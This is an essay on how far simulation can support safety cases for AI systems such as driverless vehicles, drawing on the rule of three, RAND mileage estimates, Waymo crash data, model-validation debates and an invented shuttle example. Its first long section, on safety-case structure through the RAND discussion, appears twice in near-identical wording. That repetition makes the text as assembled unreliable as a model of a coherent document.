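# Simulation-based safety cases for deploying AI systems: how far they are valid

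## Safety cases, simulators and AI systems in feedback loops

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers now write safety cases for AI systems that drive vehicles, balance power grids, adjust a patient's treatment or act inside computer networks. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, because the failures that matter are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in service. The case therefore depends on how the system performs in the simulator and how closely the simulator resembles the place where the system will work. Automated driving has the most developed rules and the most data. A draft United Nations regulation, which the British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises, would require manufacturers to present a safety case and submit their test methods, including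 simulation, for evaluation.

### What a safety case contains

The parts are a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions. An invented driverless shuttle service, which runs on fixed routes in a town, gives an example in three lines:

- Claim: on its approved routes the shuttle has at most 1 injury collision per million km.
- Argument: the simulator resembles those routes and their traffic so closely that a low collision rate in simulation implies a low rate on the street.
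- Evidence: the shuttle has driven 50 million simulated km without an injury collision.

The assumptions are whatever else must be true for the three lines to hold together. The software on the street must be the version the developer tested, the brakes must be in the same condition as in the simulator, and the town must not later reroute its lorries past the school. Developers often don't write these assumptions down, which makes them hard to check.

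The shuttle's safety claim covers only the approved routes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims like this, that safety holds only under constraints, from claims that assert safety directly. The constraints make up the operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and users the system is approved for.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, provides a fuller template. Its argument starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then splits into two branches. One covers operation inside the defined operating context, where the developer must identify the hazardous scenarios and show that the design mitigates them. The other covers excursions, planned or not,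 beyond that context. At certain points the developer must also justify trusting something the case relies on, for instance by arguing that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. In the shuttle's case, the middle line most needs this support, because fifty million simulated km are good evidence of how the shuttle behaves in the simulator but don't show how closely the simulator resembles the town. The guidance also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given from outside, so somebody has to defend the shuttle's figure of 1 per million km on grounds other than testing.

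### Feedback and closed-loop simulation

A dynamic system is one whose next state depends on its present state as well as on what acts on it now. Let x be the state of the shuttle and the street around it, u the shuttle's commands to steering, brake and motor, and w everything outside the shuttle's control, such as a gust of wind or a child running after a ball. Then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

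The software observes the state x only through sensor readings, y(t) = h(x(t)). In the simplest case, it computes the next command from them, u(t) = π(y(t)). The command changes the state, which changes the next reading and therefore the next command. Engineers call this loop feedback. It also occurs when a dosing algorithm changes the blood sugar it will measure an hour later, or when a software agent edits a file it will read again.

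In a closed-loop simulation, the driving software π runs as it would on the road, while a computer calculates approximations of f and h. The alternative is to replay a recording. Suppose the recorded vehicle stayed 20 metres behind a bus, and the new software brakes earlier than the recorded driver did. In the replay, the next camera frame still shows the bus 20 metres ahead, despite the braking. In a closed loop, the gap opens, a simulated car may cut into it, and the software has to respond to a situation it helped create. Small errors can also compound in a closed loop, because a slightly wrong position estimate shifts the vehicle, which then takes its next reading from the wrong place. The two kinds of test can give different results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping study of 235 papers, cites experiments in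 which offline and online evaluation disagreed about which inputs cause failures.

Parts of the loop can be physical. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real driving software in a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, such as the vehicle's control computer, and vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a real vehicle on a track among virtual traffic. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, these labels do not specify which components are simulated, so a developer who writes "hardware-in-the-loop" in a safety case still has to list the simulated components.

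### Verification and validation

Verification establishes that the programmers built a simulator's model as specified, but only validation compares the model with reality, and it does so for a particular use.

The specification for the shuttle's brakes sets the deceleration at 6 metres per second squared, so from 10 metres per second (36 km/h) the shuttle should stop in 10²/(2 × 6), or about 8.3 metres. If the simulator computes 8.3 metres, the braking model passes verification. But if the real shuttle manages only 3 metres per second squared on wet leaves, it needs 16.7 metres and could hit a pedestrian whom the simulated shuttle would stop well short of. The code has no bug, but the model is wrong for wet leaves. It may still be valid for dry summer roads, which is why validation always concerns a stated use and never the simulator in general.

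*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) states that test results have value in a safety case only if the methods and tools behind them are also validated. This requirement covers the scenario database, the tools that select and sample scenarios, and the models of sensors, vehicles and people, as well as the physics. For example, even a perfect braking model is of little help in assessing safety on wet roads if the sampling tool rarely selects them.

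### Why developers simulate

Developers use simulators partly for practical reasons. A simulator can repeat a near-collision exactly and run thousands of variants in parallel without endangering anyone. Developers also change their software often, and each change may require new evidence. Waymo (2026), the American robotaxi operator, reports nearly 200 million real driverless miles and "billions of miles in virtual worlds". Its newest simulator generates scenes with an AI model trained on video. The company says the purpose is to explore situations that its fleet has never observed, as quoted in The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

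The deeper reason is statistical. Suppose that harmful events occur independently at a constant rate λ per unit of exposure, where a unit might be a million km. The probability of seeing none in n units is e^(−λn). Now look for the rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n trials without an event would have less than a 5% chance. That makes 3/n a 95% upper confidence bound, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it for cases where a new operation has produced no disasters yet. They recommended it for more than 30 patients, since the approximation is rough below that. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something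 that hasn't happened yet*, applies it to 20 proofread pages without a typo and gets an upper bound of 15% on the chance that a page has one; the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/20), gives 13.9%.

For road deaths, n has to be very large. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate for American human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the first entry in the table is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles, all driven without a death. The years in the table are for a test fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

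| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

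Estimating the rate to a given precision takes more miles as the vehicles improve, since better vehicles produce fewer events to count. Showing that their rate is lower than that of human drivers takes more miles the closer the two rates are. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the vehicles' safety before release. They called for simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, but warned that uncertainty would remain even with these. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, lists models from Mobileye and Volvo that also put the required distance at billions of miles.

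Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles when the report appeared. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter. The road data are now informative about injuries. Waymo calculates that it has 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 81% fewer over an earlier 50 million miles, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. In Austin, however, the institute found a total crash rate 4% above that of human drivers. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to isolate fatal crashes, and at 50 million miles a quarter, the 11 billion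 miles in the table would take about 55 years.

Nearly all of this evidence also came after the decision to deploy, which a safety case has to support. Waymo could collect its miles because it had already put driverless cars on the street. It describes the road data as "retrospective validation" and uses its safety case to judge readiness for release.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to Kalra and Paddock's way of counting because it treats a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Engineers always know more than that about a vehicle they build, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. The objection seems right to me in substance, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. If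 that earlier confidence came from a simulator, it depends on how credible the simulator is.

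## Safety cases, simulators and AI systems in feedback loops

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers now write safety cases for AI systems that drive vehicles, balance power grids, adjust a patient's treatment or act inside computer networks. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, because the failures that matter are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in service. Such a case depends on both how the system performs in the simulator and how closely the simulator resembles the place where the system will work. Automated driving has the most developed rules and the most data. A draft United Nations regulation, summarised in the British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), would require a safety case and an evaluation of the manufacturer's test methods, including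 simulation.

### What a safety case contains

The parts are a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions. An invented driverless shuttle service, which runs on fixed routes in a town, gives an example in three lines:

- Claim: on its approved routes the shuttle has at most 1 injury collision per million km.
- Argument: the simulator resembles those routes and their traffic so closely that a low collision rate in simulation implies a low rate on the street.
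- Evidence: the shuttle has driven 50 million simulated km without an injury collision.

The assumptions are the other conditions that the three lines depend on. The software on the street must be the version that the developer tested, the brakes must be in the condition that the simulator assumes, and the town must not reroute its lorries past the school next spring. People can check these assumptions only if the developer writes them down.

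The shuttle's safety claim applies only to the approved routes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates direct claims of safety from claims that a system is safe only under certain constraints, and the shuttle's claim is the second kind. The constraints make up the operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and users the system is approved for.

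*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) at the University of York, provides a fuller template. Its top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. One branch of the argument covers operation inside the defined operating context, where the developer must identify the hazardous scenarios and show that the design mitigates them. The other covers planned and unplanned operation outside that context. At certain points the developer must also give reasons to trust an item that the case relies on, such as the completeness of the list of hazardous scenarios. In the shuttle's safety case, the argument needs this support most, because 50 million simulated km are not evidence that the simulator resembles the town. The guidance also assumes that "sufficiently safe" has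 already been defined elsewhere, so somebody has to justify the shuttle's figure of 1 per million km on grounds other than testing.

### Feedback and closed-loop simulation

A dynamic system is one whose next state depends on its present state as well as on what acts on it now. Let x be the state of the shuttle and the street around it, u the shuttle's commands to steering, brake and motor, and w everything outside the shuttle's control, such as a gust of wind or a child running after a ball. Then

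x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

The software has no direct access to the state x. It receives sensor readings, y(t) = h(x(t)), and in the simplest case computes the next command from them, u(t) = π(y(t)). The command changes the state, which changes the next reading and so the next command. Engineers call this feedback. It also occurs when a dosing algorithm changes the blood sugar that it will measure an hour later, or when a software agent edits a file that it will read again.

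In a closed-loop simulation, the driving software π runs much as it would on the road, while a computer calculates approximations of f and h. The alternative is to replay a recording. Suppose the recorded vehicle stayed 20 metres behind a bus, and the new software brakes earlier than the recorded driver did. In the replay, the next camera frame still shows the bus 20 metres ahead. In a closed loop, the gap opens, a simulated car may cut into it, and the software has to respond to a situation it helped create. Small errors can also compound in a closed loop, because a slightly wrong position estimate shifts the vehicle, which then takes its next reading from a slightly wrong place. The choice between replay and closed loop affects results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping study of 235 papers, cites work in which offline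 and online evaluation identified different inputs as causing failures.

Parts of the loop can be physical. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the driving software in a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, such as the vehicle's control computer, and vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a real vehicle into a partly or fully virtual environment. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that these labels do not specify which components are real, so a developer who writes "hardware-in-the-loop" in a safety case still has to list the real ones.

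### Verification and validation

Verification establishes that a simulator's programmers built the model as specified, whereas validation compares the model with reality for a particular use.

The specification sets the shuttle's braking deceleration at 6 metres per second squared, so from 10 metres per second (36 km/h) it should stop in 10²/(2 × 6), or about 8.3 metres. If the simulator computes 8.3 metres, the braking model passes verification. But if the real shuttle manages only 3 metres per second squared on wet leaves, it needs 16.7 metres to stop and hits a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, where the simulated shuttle would have stopped in time. The code has no bug, but the model is not valid for wet leaves. It may still be valid for dry summer roads, which is why a simulator is always validated for a stated use rather than in general.

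*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) holds that test results have value in a safety case only if the methods and tools behind them are also validated. This validation must cover the scenario database, the tools that select and sample scenarios, and the models of sensors, vehicles and people. Even a perfect braking model is of little help if the sampling tool rarely selects wet roads.

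### Why developers simulate

Some of the reasons for using simulation are practical. A simulator can repeat a near-collision and run many variants of it in parallel without putting anyone in danger. Software changes can also require new evidence, which is cheaper to gather on a computer than on the road. Waymo (2026), the American robotaxi operator, reports nearly 200 million real driverless miles and "billions of miles in virtual worlds". The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes the company as saying that it also uses simulation to explore situations its fleet has never observed.

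The deeper reason is statistical. Suppose that harmful events occur independently at a constant rate λ per unit of exposure, where a unit might be a million km. The probability of seeing none in n units is e^(−λn). Now look for the rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate a run without events would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons of the rule for operations that have not yet produced a disaster, and states it for more than 30 patients. The approximation is less accurate with fewer cases. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened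 yet* (Cook, 2010) applies it to 20 proofread pages without a typo and gets a bound of 15% per page, while the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/20), gives 13.9%.

For road deaths, n has to be enormous. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate for American human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the first entry below, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million miles, all of them without a death. The times in brackets are for a test fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

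| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

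Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that automated vehicles were safe before release. They called for simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and warned that uncertainty would remain even then. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, lists models from Mobileye and Volvo that also required billions of miles.

Since these estimates were published, driving on public roads has produced informative data on injuries but not yet on deaths. Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and about 1.3 million autonomous miles when the report appeared. The same programme, now Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter. Waymo calculates 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The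 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers, found 81% fewer over an earlier 50 million miles, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, though in Austin it found a total crash rate 4% above that of human drivers. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to isolate fatal crashes, and at the present pace the 11 billion miles in the table would take about 55 years.

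All these driverless miles also came after Waymo decided to put cars without drivers on the street, which is the decision a safety case has to support. Waymo describes the road data as "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by its safety case.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its accident-free mileage. Nobody develops a vehicle without precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. The objection is fair, but strong claims remain hard to prove, as the post concedes, and confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. If that earlier confidence came from a simulator, the safety case depends on whether the simulator justified it.

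### The shuttle's record and two ways to misread it

Fifty million simulated km without an injury collision give the hypothetical shuttle an upper bound of 3/50, or 0.06 injury collisions per million km, far below the target of 1. Showing on the road that the shuttle meets the target would take 3 million km without an injury collision. Ten shuttles covering 200 km a day each would need a little over four years to drive that far.

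They would also need luck. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* converts Waymo's figures to 0.42 injury crashes per million km, against 2.34 for the human benchmark. A shuttle with Waymo's rate would comfortably meet the target, but it would have about a 28% chance (e^(−1.26)) of completing 3 million km without an injury collision. After one collision, the distance required rises to about 4.7 million km.

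The 0.06 that the developer prefers bounds the collision rate only inside the simulator. Another 50 million simulated km would halve it to 0.03, but would not add conditions missing from the simulator, such as wet leaves on the road. The claim would survive a simulator that understated the rate tenfold, since 0.06 is nearly 17 times smaller than 1. But we cannot tell from the simulated km whether the understatement is tenfold or a hundredfold.

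Lambertenghi and colleagues name two errors that can follow from a gap between simulation and reality. A simulator more benign than reality produces false confidence, because failures that would happen on the street never appear in the test. If every simulated pedestrian waits at the kerb, the shuttle's clean record doesn't show that it can avoid one who steps into the road. The opposite error is the false alarm, a simulated failure that does not recur in reality. A simulated laser scanner might return phantom obstacles from puddles, and engineers might then spend a month fixing hard braking that the real sensor would never have caused. False confidence is the more serious error for the public, but false alarms can also be dangerous if the fix makes the real vehicle slower to brake. Both errors can occur in the same simulator and cancel out in the total. If simulation and track tests each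 produce five failures, the results look like agreement even when no failure occurred in both.

Anyone who writes or judges such a case therefore has to ask which claims a simulation can support. A harder question is how developers can find unmodelled instabilities and manage the ones they have not found. These are growing deviations or oscillations that the real system can produce but the model cannot, because it omits a delay, a coupling or a component. Another question is whether the case needs support after release from a monitored rollout, which increases exposure in stages that each depend on the results of the previous one, and from online control, which changes the system's actions during operation to keep it safe.

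## Stating what the simulation is meant to show

"The shuttle is safe, as 50 million simulated km show" could mean that engineers found no way to make it crash, that it performs better than the previous version, or that it will injure fewer people than some agreed number. These claims require different things of the simulator, and each can be false even if the simulation ran correctly. The developer therefore has to choose a claim before anyone can judge whether the simulator is good enough to support it.

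### Five claims, from the least demanding to the most

The least demanding claim is that a failure is possible. Suppose the simulated shuttle hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. One such run is enough to support the claim, and the simulator only has to be right about that sequence of events. The claim is false if the sequence cannot happen in the town, for instance because the simulated pedestrian went from standing to sprinting in a tenth of a second. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which only some of the failures found in simulation recurred on a physical vehicle. Engineers can often find out whether a failure is possible by recreating it with a dummy on a test track.

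A simulator can correctly show that design A is safer than design B even if it has errors, as long as they affect both designs alike. If it makes every stopping distance 10% too short, it still ranks the better design first. But errors that affect one design more than the other can reverse the ranking. Suppose A takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while B reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 4. From 10 metres per second, A stops in 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 metres and B in 2 + 12.5 = 14.5, so a simulator that models only dry roads ranks A first. On wet leaves, neither can brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, so A needs 21.7 metres and B needs 18.7.

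The next claim is that the shuttle handles a listed scenario, such as a child running out between parked cars on a dry street. The absolute distances have to be right, because there is no comparison with a second design in which the simulator's errors could cancel. If the simulated shuttle stops 0.4 metres short of the child, and the braking model's stopping distance may be wrong by a metre, the pass is weak evidence that the real shuttle would stop in time. The scenario also covers many events. The child may run at 2 or 4 metres per second, in shade or against a low sun, and the shuttle may pass at every setting the developer tried but fail at one in between.

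A claim that the failure rate is below a number depends on everything the shuttle will meet:

rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here f is how often a situation occurs per million km, and p is the probability that it ends in an injury collision. The simulator can estimate each p, but the frequencies have to come from the town. Suppose a pedestrian steps out close ahead of the shuttle on wet leaves 20 times per million km, and one encounter in ten injures someone. That situation alone contributes 2 injury collisions per million km, twice the shuttle's target. If the scenario generator produces the encounter only once in 100 million km, the developer should expect 50 million simulated km to pass without an injury collision. The upper bound on the injury collision rate from such a record applies only to the mix of situations that the generator produced.

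The most demanding claim is that no serious failure mode is missing. It covers everything the real shuttle can do, including what the simulator cannot represent. If the simulator omits the radio delay between the shuttle and its remote operator, it will never produce an oscillation that the delay causes. A single serious failure mode missed in this way makes the claim false. Simulation can help find failure modes, but developers also need hazard analysis, physical tests and experience with similar vehicles.

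This order is only a rule of thumb. A comparison can be harder to support than a single scenario if the two designs differ in the part that the simulator models badly, as in the braking example.

### Why agreement with observations does not prove a model

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They used "verification" to mean demonstrating that a model is true, which is much stronger than an engineer's check that code matches its specification. Their examples were groundwater and geochemical models, including those for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

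The logical part of the argument is that a model's prediction can come true for reasons other than the model being right. Oreskes and colleagues compare this to a person who says she will stay at home and work if it rains. A visitor who finds her at her desk cannot conclude that it is raining. Nor can a visitor who finds her out in the rain conclude that she lied about her plans, because a death in the family may have called her away. Natural systems are open in the sense that events outside the stated conditions can intervene, and modellers never have complete data on the conditions themselves.

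Different models can also produce the same output, for example when two errors cancel. Suppose the real shuttle reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while the simulated one reacts in two-thirds of a second and brakes at 6. From 10 metres per second both stop in 15 metres, so a track test at that speed would not reveal the errors. From 15 metres per second the real shuttle needs 30 metres to stop and the simulated one about 28.8.

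Calibration can hide errors as well. Some hydrologists fit a model to one part of their data and test it on the rest. When the test fails, they usually adjust the model again, so the test data are also used for fitting. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately.

In their view, a good match with observations only partly confirms a model. More observations, and more varied ones, strengthen the confirmation, so a model is worth testing even under conditions unlike those of its intended use. They hold that where public safety is at stake, the modeller must show how closely the model corresponds to the world and where the correspondence ends.

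### Adequacy for a purpose

Researchers disagreed about what followed from this. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors called validation essential and others called it impossible. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks "the model" is the wrong thing to confirm. Modellers usually know their model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. People who believe that good results have confirmed the model may trust results that the tests never covered.

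Parker proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a purpose. By her definition, a model meant for repeated use is adequate only if users are very likely to achieve the purpose whenever they use it in a specified way and in specified circumstances. One of her examples is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center would use to predict whether water will exceed hazardous levels at particular places over 48 hours. In a talk, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), Parker discussed a real case in which climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

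By this standard, the braking model with the cancelling errors is not good enough for a ring road at 54 km/h, but it may be good enough for a shuttle that never exceeds 36 km/h, because below that speed it slightly overstates the stopping distance (5.4 metres instead of 5.0 from 5 metres per second), which errs on the safe side.

How well a developer can establish adequacy depends on the claim. Parker distinguishes direct tests of a model, in a sample of its intended uses, from indirect tests, in other uses. For example, scientists would not want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to test a model of how radioactive material spreads. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but success on simple terrain is weak evidence for complex terrain. A shuttle developer can test a listed scenario directly by staging it on a track. But a direct test of a failure rate would need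 the millions of road km that simulation was meant to replace, and no finite test can show that nothing is missing. The developer has to rely on indirect tests for these last two claims, so Parker's reply to Oreskes and colleagues is strongest for more modest claims, and their doubts mostly still apply to these two.

Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to a version of this reply. A group working on the repository had proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Their objection was that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate.

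Developers also have to explain why their evidence, taken together, is enough. Parker describes a team that evaluated a model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta. The team got favourable answers to a series of questions about the model's design and performance and concluded that the model was adequate, but did not explain why those answers were enough. In a safety case, that explanation is the argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

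### When slightly wrong equations give very wrong predictions

Every simulator has some structural model error, meaning that its equations differ at least slightly from the system's true dynamics. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that even a slight error of this kind can ruin a nonlinear model's predictions. This is the "hawkmoth effect", the counterpart of the butterfly effect, in which small differences in a system's starting state grow into large ones.

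Their example is an imaginary fish pond. Let r be the fish population as a fraction of the maximum the pond can hold. The model for the next week's population is

r(t+1) = 4r(t)(1 − r(t)),

while the true law, with ε = 0.1, is

r(t+1) = (1 − ε) · 4r(t)(1 − r(t)) + ε · (16/5)(r(t) − 2r(t)³ + r(t)⁴).

Over one week the two laws never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 possible starting states, all consistent with one true state, and ran them forward under both laws. The resulting distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. When they repeated the experiment with 2,048 starting distributions, the model's probabilities after eight weeks agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

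The discrepancy grows this fast because the model's equation doubles a small difference about once a week on average. If each week also adds an error of up to 0.005, the discrepancy after t weeks is of the order of 0.005(2ᵗ − 1). That is 0.015 after two weeks, 0.075 after four, and more than the whole range of r by the eighth.

Forecasters deal with the butterfly effect by running a model from many starting states and reporting probabilities. In *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, Bradley, Frigg and colleagues argue that this does not help with structural error, because every run uses the same wrong equation. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model should first show that it is structurally stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the equations change the trajectories only a little.

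*The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin, 2016) responds to the argument as a challenge to climate modelling. *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, also by Winsberg and Goodwin, treats it as an argument by analogy, which is weaker for models that differ from the pond in relevant ways. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) examines the mathematics. A system is structurally stable only if every sufficiently similar system behaves like a slightly distorted copy of it for all time. It lacks this property if even one similar system fails to do so, even slightly. A lack of structural stability therefore does not imply that errors become large or grow quickly. The paper gives the example of the solar system, which is structurally unstable but which astronomers can predict well.

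Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural error is sometimes the main problem. Seven to ten days ahead, a European weather model predicted Hurricane Sandy's landfall in New York very accurately, while an American model predicted that the storm would go out to sea. Viscosity plays no role in most of the air around an aircraft, but a model without it leaves out something the aircraft needs to fly. They conclude that modellers have to examine the evidence case by case. Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* and restate their claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities for decisions.

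Nabergall and colleagues have the better case on the mathematics. Frigg and colleagues had themselves said that they knew of no rigorous proof of the general claim. The dispute over the burden of proof matters less for a safety case than for climate science, because the developer has to justify the simulator anyway. That justification has to be specific to the simulator used. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite work in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

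### Short-horizon control and long-run prediction

The pond also shows why structural error is less of a threat to control. Suppose a keeper counts the fish every week and uses the model only to decide what to do until the next count. Each count replaces the prediction, so, apart from counting errors, the model's error never exceeds 0.005. If the counts arrive four weeks late, the error is about 0.075, fifteen times as large. A shuttle that measures its surroundings ten times a second and plans a few seconds ahead is like the keeper with fresh counts. But if a simulator omits a delay in the feedback, the real corrections will arrive later than the simulated ones.

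A failure rate over millions of km is a long-run prediction, so the simulation has to match the real frequency of collisions but not individual trips. Frigg and colleagues found that the pond's two distributions became more similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, though they warn against expecting this in other systems.

Even a small error in the probabilities can do serious damage if someone relies on them repeatedly. Frigg and colleagues imagine a casino whose owner sets odds from the model's four-week forecasts, which look nearly right. The gamblers know no more than the owner, and each bets on events within a fixed range of probabilities. In 2,048 simulated casinos, most went bankrupt after a few rounds and the last one after 40. An operator who accepts a simulated collision rate relies on the model's probabilities in the same way on every trip. By contrast, a controller that keeps two metres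 in reserve relies only on the error being smaller than two metres.

### Defeaters and the choice of situations

A developer can record such doubts in the safety case as defeaters, which are reasons why an argument might fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. For example, the shuttle might hit a dummy in a track test of a scenario that it passed in simulation. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim but not to believe the opposite. For example, the simulated pedestrians might always wait at the kerb.

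The developer answers defeaters with further claims and evidence, so the case grows as reviewers find more defeaters. Reviewers can look for them by writing a counter-case to refute the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues regard how to calculate overall confidence from the remaining doubts as a research topic, and expect that many developers will have to judge it qualitatively.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, point out that even a perfect simulation leaves open which events to simulate. This is an undercutting defeater for arguments based on simulated mileage. Developers can make rare events more frequent in simulation than on the road, but only if they know about them. Somebody still has to drive just as far to discover these events, although human drivers in ordinary cars can cover much of that distance.

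Data from human drivers have gaps too. If drivers usually slow down before tight bends, the data may not show that an automatic braking system works badly there. An automated vehicle that takes the bend faster could have a problem that no one had recorded.

Fixing failures one by one may also achieve less than it seems. Suppose 1,000 rare situations each cause one injury collision per 1,000 million km. Together they cause 1 per million km, which is the shuttle's entire allowance. In 50 million km the developer would encounter about 49 of these situations, and fixing them all would reduce the rate only to about 0.95 per million km. If the developer then repeated the same 50 million km, there would be no injury collisions, even though 951 of the situations remained. Koopman and colleagues call this the pesticide paradox, because repeated tests eliminate only the bugs that those tests can find.

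Rare events can also happen together, but the rule of three assumes they are independent. A flood or a street full of Halloween costumes can affect every shuttle in the town on the same day, before engineers can fix the software.

### Rewriting the shuttle's claim

The developer can now replace "the shuttle is safe, as 50 million simulated km show" with two statements:

- Simulation result: software version 3.1 drove 50 million simulated km, sampled from scenario distribution D, without an injury collision. With 95% confidence, its rate in the simulator under D is at most 0.06 per million km.
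- Safety claim: on the approved routes, in daylight, on dry roads and at no more than 36 km/h, the same software will have at most 1 injury collision per million km during its first year, provided that the assumptions below hold.

| Assumption | Possible defeater | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| D contains the situations that matter on these routes, about as often as they occur | D omits the end of the school day | Traffic counts and recordings from human-driven vehicles on the routes |
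| Under the stated conditions, the real collision rate is at most 16 times the simulated bound | Simulated pedestrians always wait at the kerb | Comparisons with track tests and recorded pedestrian behaviour |
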